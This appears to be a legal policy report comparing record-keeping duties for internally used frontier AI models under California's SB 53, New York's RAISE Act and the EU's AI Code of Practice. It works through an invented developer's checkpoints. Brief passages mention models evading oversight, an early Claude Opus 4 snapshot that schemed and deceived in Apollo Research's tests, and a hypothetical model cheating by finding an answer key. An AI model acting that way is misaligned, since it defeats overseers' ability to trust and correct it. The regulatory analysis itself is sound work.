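# Record-keeping duties for internally used frontier AI models in California, New York and the European Union

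## The three sets of rules and the terms they use

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They use these models internally before releasing them, and some never reach the public. Three sets of rules now affect what a developer has to write down about this internal use: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). The main aim of all three is to make developers manage severe risks and tell others about them. The record-keeping duties are incidental to that aim and scattered through the texts.

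### Weights, checkpoints and versions

A frontier AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The enacted text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, which is why all three sets of rules address protecting the weights.

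A model's weights change throughout training, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, as they go, at least so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware failure. A long training run can leave a great many checkpoints. Developers then pick a promising one and train it further, perhaps on conversations or programming tasks. Several models that behave quite differently can come from the same checkpoint, so a company may hold many related models rather than a single product.

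"Version" here means a checkpoint, or a checkpoint with particular tools or safeguards, that a developer tests or uses as a distinct thing. Suppose a company's public product runs a checkpoint with content filters, while its engineers run the same checkpoint without the filters and with access to the internal code base. Those are two versions of one checkpoint. A safety test of the filtered version may provide rather little information about the unfiltered one.

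Developers have to run a model internally to find out whether it is fit to release. They also use models to write the company's software, run experiments, and produce or grade training data for the next model. Some models are never released because they cost too much to serve to millions of people, a better successor overtakes them, or the developer judges a public release too dangerous. Internal use can also be less restricted than public use, since staff may want a model that refuses less or has access to systems that no customer can reach.

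California's legislators treated internal use as a source of risk in its own right. SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers a developer's development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment. The largest developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

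Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving an outside firm a model to test is therefore not deployment. The nearest EU term is "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the Union. Many duties start when a model is deployed or placed on the market, which may never happen to a model that stays inside the company.

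### The three regimes

SB 53 is a California statute, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of computing. It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES). A large one must also publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk, and periodically send OES a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's Attorney General enforces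 the law. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison of the two state laws by the law firm Cooley.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment, which replaced the original in full, on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, gives the chronology. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. It will apply to frontier developers and large frontier developers that develop, deploy or operate a model wholly or partly in New York, and it uses California's thresholds to define both groups. They will send their reports to DIGIT, a new office in the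 state's Department of Financial Services.

Much of what people wrote about the RAISE Act in 2025 therefore describes a law that never took effect. The original would have required a yearly independent audit and forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both provisions went, along with the protections for employees who raise safety concerns and a duty to keep records of tests. In their place came text that Cooley traces largely to California's law. New York did add some things of its own. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. DIGIT can also write regulations, including additional reporting or publication requirements, a power that California did not give to OES. New York's list of duties could therefore grow without another vote in the legislature. (Illinois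 has enacted a frontier-AI law too, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records; it falls outside the comparison here.)

The Code is voluntary, and the binding law is the EU's AI Act. Article 53 of the Act sets duties for all providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for the few models that pose "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most advanced ones. Independent experts drafted the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a way for providers to show compliance with those articles. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, receives providers' submissions. A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act but must show compliance another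 way. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Who has signed the Code

In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI are the best known as developers of large general-purpose models. The others are IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Dweve, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. Elon Musk's company xAI is not one of the 21. It signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. xAI had announced in July 2025 that it would sign that chapter, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on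 safety and security in EU's AI* (2025).

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The list of signatories was longer at the start, as that headline suggests, and it still changes. The European Commission listed a firm named Accexible in April 2026, but it was no longer listed by September.

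A developer's presence on the list is limited evidence that the Safety and Security chapter affects it, because the chapter matters only for models with systemic risk and most of the 21 developers probably have none. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that neither builds such a model nor intends to may still opt into the chapter, and should then specify which of its models the chapter will cover. The public list does not show which developers signed up to which chapters. The chapter very likely governs the largest developers on the list, but it is much less clear that it has any practical effect on the rest.

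### What changed in Europe in 2026

The EU did change its timetable in 2026, but not for these duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and a wider enforcement role for the AI Office among the other changes. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). (The more than 180 signatories in the same story appear to belong to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

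From that date the AI Office could demand information, require access to a model, or order a recall. The first formal requests date from 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

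The text of the Code seems not to have changed since July 2025. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of the Code's Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study interprets the existing measures and offers a checklist for applying them.

### Federal pre-emption of the state laws

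Pre-emption is the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. As of December 2026, no federal statute pre-empts SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these attempts. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted where they conflict with a federal scheme.

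Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to do this. No court has settled the question. Suits by xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's law might have tested it, but the state rewrote the law in May 2026 before any court ruled on them. That is some evidence that federal pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court victory.

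Congress could limit state AI laws by statute. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Two of those three areas are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although the word "new" makes it arguable whether the bar would cover existing laws. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed a "floor", under which the federal law would displace only state laws that are less protective. It remains unclear who would decide which laws are more protective.

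The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, when a House with a Democratic majority takes over. For now, a developer has to plan for both state laws to apply.

### Creating, keeping, sending and publishing

The rules impose separate duties to create a record, keep it, send it to an authority, and publish it. A developer can have one of these duties without the others.

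The Code's Model Documentation Form is a standard form for recording a model's name and version, architecture, training, and use of computing and energy. A signatory must fill it in before placing the model on the market, keep it for at least ten years, and send it to the AI Office on request. The Code encourages signatories to publish the form but does not require it.

Under SB 53, a large developer must write and publish its framework. It submits its summary of internal-use risk to OES in confidence. The California Legislature exempted that summary from the state's public-records law, so the public may never see it. If a developer blacks out part of a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

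A duty to publish the current framework does not, on its own, require a developer to keep last year's version. Sending a two-page summary of a risk assessment satisfies a duty to send one, but does not settle whether the developer must keep the underlying test results. Developers keep many records, such as training logs, for engineering reasons, but if no rule requires them to keep those records, they may delete them to free up disk space.

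### A checkpoint registry as a yardstick

A checkpoint registry is a single list of every checkpoint a developer holds, with seven fields for each. If an internal model does something alarming, an investigator could use the registry to find out exactly which weights were running, where other copies of them exist, and whether anyone had tested them.

1. Identity: a label that picks out this checkpoint and no other. A product name won't do, because one name can cover several checkpoints.
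2. Parent and training compute: the checkpoint from which the developer trained this one, and the total computing behind it so far.
3. Location of copies, including backups and any copies with cloud providers or outside testers.
4. Users and purposes: which teams or automated systems run it, and for what.
5. Tests run on that exact checkpoint. Results from its parent are useful, but further training can add abilities or wear away safeguards.
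6. Safeguards: the filters, monitoring and access limits around it in use.
7. Date of retirement or deletion. A developer that retires a checkpoint stops using it but still has the file, which a thief could steal or an engineer restart. After deletion nobody can do either, and nobody can repeat a test on it.

None of the three texts uses this list, and a developer does not breach them by lacking such a registry. This report compares the records that the rules do require against the list. A complete registry would help anyone who wanted to steal model weights find them, so the reasons for having one support creating and keeping it, and perhaps showing it to a regulator, but hardly ever publishing it.

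## Deciding which models and versions the rules cover

A developer has to work out which of its models each set of rules covers before it can know what records to keep. The same model can be covered in the EU but not in California or New York, because the EU's computing threshold is a tenth of theirs. The EU also ties its main documents to different events than the two states do.

### An example developer

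An invented company serves as the example from here on. Its revenue is above $500 million a year, it has offices in California and New York, and it has signed the Code, including the Safety and Security chapter. Four of its checkpoints matter:

- P is a base model. Training it took 9 × 10^25 computing operations.
- R1 is a model that the company trained further from P, which brought the total to 1.2 × 10^26. Staff use it from 1 March 2027 to write software and run experiments. The company never releases it.
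- H is R1 without its refusals. A short extra round of training removed them and added almost nothing to the total. The company keeps H for testing, since refusals can mask what a model is able to do.
- R2 is a model that the company trained from R1, which brought the total to 1.3 × 10^26. The company releases it in the US and the EU on 1 September 2027.

All three sets of rules will be in force on both dates.

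### The state tests

Both state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, an operation being one basic arithmetic step. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. So a model that only forecasts the weather probably falls outside both laws, however much computing its training used.

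Developers rarely train a model in a single run, so the rule for counting computing power matters about as much as the threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same rule.

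A model's total therefore includes the computing used to train its parent, but not the computing used to train models later built from it. R1's own training took only 3 × 10^25 operations, but adding P's 9 × 10^25 brings its total to 1.2 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. P's total stays at 9 × 10^25, a tenth below the threshold, so P is not a frontier model in either state, although it accounts for three-quarters of R1's total.

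A model can also cross the threshold partway through a training run. R1 crossed it a third of the way through its training, when it had added 10^25 operations to P's total. Only the checkpoints that the company saved after that point in the run are frontier models.

Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, and neither legislature specified whether that computing counts toward the threshold. The Commission does count it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The example takes 9 × 10^25 operations as P's full count. If the company had also spent more than 10^25 operations generating P's training data, and a court held that they counted, P would be a frontier model.

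A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a frontier model, and the computing it intends to use counts as well as the computing it has already used. The example company therefore qualifies no later than the day it starts training R1, before it has any frontier model.

The company's revenue also makes it a *large* frontier developer. Revenue in 2026 decides the duties for 2027, so a company near the revenue threshold could gain or lose large-developer status each January. The test includes affiliates' revenue, so a small lab with a high-revenue parent company counts as large. A frontier developer below the threshold that used its model only internally would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a frontier AI framework or send an internal-use summary.

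Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California has no register of covered developers. The state therefore depends on companies to apply these tests to themselves. New York's disclosure statement identifies the large developers but not their models.

#### Deployment and internal use

A developer can deploy a model without releasing it to the public. Letting one third party run, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software, is enough. The example company would be deploying R1 if it privately let one business partner use it to write code. It would not be deploying H by giving it to an outside firm that tests for dangerous abilities, because of the exception for development and evaluation. Neither law defines "third party", so there is some doubt about whether a sister company under the same owner counts as one.

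The duty to publish a transparency report depends entirely on this test. A developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The company never deploys R1, so it never has to publish a report for R1 in either state, even if every engineer in the company relies on the model. It doesn't have to publish one for H either. It must publish one for R2 by 1 September 2027.

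R1 is still subject to both laws' duties for frontier models in general. The company's framework must cover how the company manages the risks of internal use and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

Neither legislature defined "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how deeply the company has built it into other systems, or how far people rely on its output. They see this as a gap through which internal models could escape regulation, which seems somewhat overstated because the word limits only the review at the point of decision. The duties to describe how the company manages internal-use risk and to send summaries of any assessments of that risk have no such limit. The missing definition does make it unclear when the review has to happen.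 Use of R1 probably isn't extensive in February, when five researchers are trying it out, but probably is in March, when several hundred engineers use it daily.

#### New York's geographic limit

The RAISE Act requires a link to New York, but SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no equivalent requirement. R2 meets the requirement if customers in the state can use it. R1 and H meet it if staff in the New York office help to train them or run them on machines there, as is assumed in this example.

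The text doesn't settle whether R1 is "operating" in part in New York when an engineer in Manhattan sends requests to a copy running in an Oregon data centre. DIGIT could presumably clarify this in regulations. Until then, a company with any technical staff in the state would be unwise to rely on the limit.

### The EU tests

The AI Act's duties for models apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't. For example, a model that only transcribes speech or plays chess is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 operations.

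The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its compute exceeds 10^25 operations in total, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter then becomes relevant. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. All four checkpoints in the example are far above 10^25 operations. P, which is not a frontier model in California or New York, is at nine times the EU threshold.

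Article 52 of the Act then requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, according to the Commission's FAQ. The example company planned a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, so it knew from the start that P would meet the threshold, and its notification was due around the time it began training. The notification must include an estimate of the computing and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

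The provider can use the notification to argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider of its decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so arguing does not delay them.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) also requires signatories to confirm a Safety and Security Framework, the EU counterpart of the states' frontier AI framework. They must do so within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The example company should therefore have its EU framework well before anyone uses R1.

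The last test is whether the provider has placed the model on the market. The Act's definition requires the provider to supply the model commercially, though it need not charge for it. R2 clearly meets that definition on 1 September 2027, but it is much harder to determine whether R1 does.

### Whether the EU rules cover a model used only internally

A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report, the detailed account of a model's risks and safeguards, by the time it places the model on the market. If internal use counts as placing on the market, the example company's report is due on 1 March 2027, when its staff start using R1. If it doesn't, the report is due six months later with R2, and a report on a model with no released descendants might never be due. The AI Office would then have little beyond the Framework, which Kwon and Casper describe as high-level.

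*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the fullest analysis of the question and calls it open. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

#### The case against coverage

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is, roughly, a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers who place systems on the market or put them into service, and a provider can put a system into service purely for its own use. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a plain reading, nobody has placed R1 on any market.

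#### The case for coverage

Pistillo's main argument gets round this with recital 97. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law.) It goes like this:

1. Bare weights are of little use to staff. To have R1 write software, the company has to connect it to code, tools and computers, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. When staff start using that system, the company puts it into service for its own use.
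3. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

R1 would then be on the market from 1 March. Kwon and Casper use the same reasoning and conclude that this interpretation would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies.

Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's internal use of fairly weak, specialised systems while exempting its most capable general-purpose ones.

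Pistillo also tries reading "placing on the market" itself more broadly, as any supply for business use, including use in the provider's own business. This reading is less convincing because, as Pistillo concedes, it would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and the legislators presumably used two terms for a reason.

#### Where recital 97 leaves the dispute

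Recital 97 also supports the other side in part, because it exempts some internal uses. The duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and that don't affect people's rights.

Another problem with relying on a recital is that it can help to interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo uses this rule to reject a reading of recital 109 that would widen the Act's research exemption. A developer could use the same rule against recital 97, since Article 2 never mentions putting a *model* into service. The outcome would probably depend on whether treating an internal model as "placed on the market" interprets those words or overrides them.

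The European Commission's guidelines follow the division in the recital. They treat a model as placed on the market if it is used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so for now compliance officers have to plan according to its interpretation.

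Whether the exemption covers R1 depends largely on the word "essential". If staff use R1 for minor tasks, the exemption applies fairly clearly. If R1 writes most of the code behind a product that the company sells in Europe, the AI Office has a good argument that the work is essential. The company might answer that its engineers could have written the code without R1, but this becomes harder to believe the more they rely on it.

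Location matters too, because putting a system into service means supplying it for use "in the Union". Pistillo notes that nobody yet knows how courts will read those words. If only staff in California and New York use R1, step 2 of the argument is weak. That step would be much stronger if an engineer used R1 from an office in Dublin. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU when people in the Union use a system's output, but that provision refers only to systems, not models.

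#### The research exemptions

Two exemptions could still remove a model from the Act. One, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo interprets this exemption by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product. By that analogy, a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's training methods would not. The analogy is imperfect because some pure science is enormous in scale, as at the particle physics laboratory CERN. But R1 writes commercial software, so it fails the "solely" test on almost any reading.

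Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. H has a reasonable claim to this exemption while the company is still testing R1. The claim weakens after 1 March, when R1 itself is in service.

### One model or several versions

The Commission treats a whole line of development as one model, so the dispute matters less for R1 than for a model with no released descendants. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) identifies the large pre-training run, the long first phase of training, as the central concept. Any later work by the original provider on the model is part of the same lifecycle. The duties apply from the start of that run through every later phase, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

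On this view, P, R1, H and R2 are one model, and the company's notification for P covers them all. Once R2 is on the market, the company can't treat R1 as a separate matter that the AI Office has no authority to ask about.

The Code needs a finer unit, because further training or the removal of safeguards can change a model's risks. Samwald and colleagues therefore gave "model" a flexible definition in the Code's glossary. One model may have many versions, which can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and the context decides which of them the word refers to:

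- For assessing and reducing systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the counterparts of those versions with few or no safeguards, and any versions in wide use.
- For comparing one model with another, for example to show that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one, "model" means a single version.

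The glossary also defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, so the risk from R1's work inside the company belongs in the assessment.

Applying the first meaning takes some judgement. On 1 September 2027, R2 is the most advanced version. R1 belongs on the list if many staff use it. H is the counterpart of R1, not of R2, so on a literal reading it leaves the list once R2 is more advanced than R1. But H should stay on the list, because the glossary presents the list as a minimum, and a version of a recent model that refuses nothing clearly adds to the risk if someone steals or misuses it. P is harder to decide because it is less capable than its descendants but probably has few safeguards.

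Under the Code's Transparency chapter, signatories prepare documentation for each model version, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). One notification can therefore lead to several sets of documents.

The table gives the resulting classification.

| Checkpoint | Total operations | California and New York | State transparency report | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 × 10^25 | Not a frontier model | No | Above 10^25; the notification dates from its training |
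| R1 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Frontier model | No, because the company never deploys it | Above 10^25; disputed whether on the market from 1 March 2027; part of the same model as R2 |
| H | Just over 1.2 × 10^26 | Frontier model | No, even if outside testers receive it | Above 10^25; a version with few safeguards, relevant to the risk assessment |
| R2 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Frontier model | Yes, by 1 September 2027 | Above 10^25; on the market from 1 September 2027 |

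In practice, a developer's checkpoints are rarely this tidy. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes throughout February, with daily fine-tuning and new tools. By March, its capabilities may be quite different. If the company judged each change too small to matter, it would owe no new disclosure until its next quarterly summary.

Both state laws largely let the developer decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new transparency report. The developer's framework must describe how it makes that decision. The Code gives more guidance, listing further training, extra tools and more computing at run time as changes that can require an updated Model Report, but the signatory still decides whether a change is material.

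## Recording tests and their results

California and New York require a developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it deploys a model, but neither state requires it to keep a full record of any test. The EU rules require far more detail, though they don't clearly require a developer to identify the exact checkpoint it tested. In December 2025 New York enacted a stricter duty that also covered internal use. The state replaced it three months later, when it had probably been in force for eight days.

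### Why the details of a test matter

A test result applies to one checkpoint under one set of conditions. Suppose the example company tests R1 on 120 hacking tasks, each of which requires the model to break into a practice server. R1's score depends on its abilities and on the testers' choices.

Testers first have to choose which checkpoint to test. One saved two weeks before the end of training may be noticeably worse at hacking than the final one, or it may refuse fewer requests. Tools also affect the results. A model with a command line can try an attack and try another if it fails, while a model that can only write text has to get everything right on the first attempt.

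Safeguards can hide a model's abilities. If R1 refuses most of the hacking tasks, its low score reflects those refusals and is weak evidence of whether it can hack. Anyone who stole the weights could train the refusals away, as the company did to make H.

Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's capabilities. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines "model elicitation" as technical work to enhance a model's capabilities systematically, so that a test measures the full range of what it can do. This means writing better prompts, allowing more attempts or more computing time, and sometimes training the model a little on similar tasks.

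The number of attempts allowed per task can change a score greatly. Suppose a model succeeds at each task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent. If testers allow one attempt per task, it scores 20%. If they allow ten and count any success, it fails a task only when all ten attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%, so it scores about 89%. Real attempts at the same task are rarely independent, which usually makes the gap smaller, but a score still means little without the number of attempts.

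Developers do test checkpoints that they never release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a system card, the safety document that many developers issue with a new model. The card included findings from Apollo Research, which had tested an early snapshot. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it internally or externally. Anthropic hadn't repeated those exact tests on later snapshots. It attributed the behaviour largely to the early snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which further training had reduced. The card also reports tests for dangerous abilities on several snapshots, including some without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

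Anthropic disclosed in that card that Apollo's findings concern a different checkpoint from the released one. Without the disclosure, the findings would have made the released model look worse than Anthropic believed it was. It would be more worrying if a reassuring result from an early checkpoint made a later one, which had learned more, seem safer than it was.

### Summaries in California and New York

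Under both state laws, a transparency report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) sets out the New York list. California's list is the same, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A system card that covers these items is enough in either state.

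Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law requires any specific test, so it is unclear how much testing a developer has to do. The example company could probably summarise its hacking tests on R2 in a paragraph. It would not have to publish the tasks, the number of attempts or the checkpoint's label.

R1 needs no transparency report, and the internal-use summary that the states do require for it is also only a summary.

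Both laws also give developers some reason to keep better records than these, because they forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. If the company wrote that R2 had done badly on hacking tasks when it had run those tasks only on R1, it might need its test records to show that it had acted in good faith.

A large developer must also comply with its own framework. If it promises in the framework to log the checkpoint for every test, it breaks the law when it fails to do so, though it can avoid that risk by promising less.

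### Detailed records in the EU

Annex XI of the AI Act sets the binding minimum in the EU. It lists the technical documentation that Article 53 requires providers to draw up and hand over on request. Section 2 requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe in detail their evaluation strategies and results, including their criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), changes such as fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together. Providers that refused to sign the Code have these duties too.

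Measure 10.1 of the Code requires much the same of signatories, partly in the same words. A signatory must keep an up-to-date, detailed description of the evaluations it conducted under the Safety and Security chapter, including their results and strategies, and give it to the AI Office on request.

Measure 7.3 goes further, because it governs the Model Report, which a signatory has to send without waiting for a request. The report must contain all results of evaluations that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each one, the signatory must describe:

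- how it conducted the evaluation, and the tests and tasks involved
- how it scored the answers
- how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare across model versions and test settings, and with human scores where those exist.

The word "all" should stop a signatory from choosing only its favorable results, although the signatory still decides which results are relevant. The signatory must also compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk from a fully elicited model. The example company would find that comparison hard to make without tests on something like H.

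A signatory must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. It must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

Five random samples are rather few. If a model cheats by finding the answer key in 10% of its transcripts, the chance that five samples include none of these is 0.9^5, or 59%. Getting that chance below 1% would take 44 samples. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, but it would do so only if it had some reason to be suspicious or asked routinely.

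#### Reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires rigorous evaluations, and the glossary makes reproducibility part of rigour. A test is reproducible if other people can get consistent results using the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions. The list doesn't mention the model's weights, but "evaluation conditions" presumably includes them, because nobody could reliably reproduce a result on different weights.

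A signatory can demonstrate reproducibility in several listed ways, such as giving the AI Office its test data, code and elicitation methods, having an outside group repeat the test, or passing peer review. Because a peer reviewer may never see the model, the standard falls somewhat short of a duty to preserve everything needed to repeat the test.

Signatories must run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at points they set in advance, such as a certain amount of training or the arrival of a new group of users. These can be simple automated tests, and they don't have to meet the requirements of Appendix 3. They may be the only tests run on an intermediate checkpoint.

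Signatories also do not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". The company could therefore use results from R1 in its report on R2 if it judged that they were still appropriate despite R2's extra training. This avoids unnecessary work, but it means that a new model's file can include results from tests of an older model.

### The duty that New York dropped

The act Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 contained a stronger record-keeping duty than California or New York has now. Section 1421(1)(d) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to record the specific tests and results behind its assessments of a frontier model, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to make this record before deploying the model, as far as was reasonably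 possible, and keep it for years afterwards.

In an earlier New York State Senate print of the bill, the recording duty covered the tests used in any assessment of a frontier model. Before passage, lawmakers narrowed it to assessments required by the act or the developer's own safety protocol, which would have excluded a researcher's informal experiments. The earlier print also included a yearly independent audit and employee protections. Lawmakers cut both before passing the bill in June 2025, not in the later amendment.

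The duty would have mattered most for models like R1. The signed act defined "deploy" to include *using* a frontier model, except to train or develop it, evaluate it or other frontier models, or comply with the law. Staff who used R1 to write ordinary company software would have been deploying it. The company would have needed a replicable test record by 1 March 2027, even if R1 never reached a customer. No current rule requires such a record as clearly for a model used only inside the company.

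Another reason R1 might not have been covered is that the old definition of a frontier model also required more than $100 million in computing costs for the final training run, and had no express rule for adding a parent's computing to the total. H would probably have come under the exception for evaluation. But if the company relied on tests of H to assess R1, it would have had to record those tests as part of R1's assessment.

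A record could arguably have been complete under the clause without identifying the checkpoint tested, because a third party can replicate a testing *procedure* on any model. The act let the Attorney General demand the full safety protocol but gave no right to see the test records. The third parties who were supposed to be able to replicate the tests had no right to see them either.

#### Who asked for the change

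The RAISE Act lost its test-record clause because its entire text was replaced. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...* that Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to strike the whole act and substitute California's wording. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the act's two sponsors, later told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on following California and that the sponsors could not persuade her staff otherwise.

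Hochul gave a general reason for adopting California's text. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her approval message, in which she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She promised published frameworks with standardized criteria instead. Her criticism is fair for a phrase like "sufficient detail", which could mean a two-page note on methods or a complete software package, but a more specific clause would have answered it. Lack of specificity is an odd reason to adopt California's text, which doesn't specify any tests.

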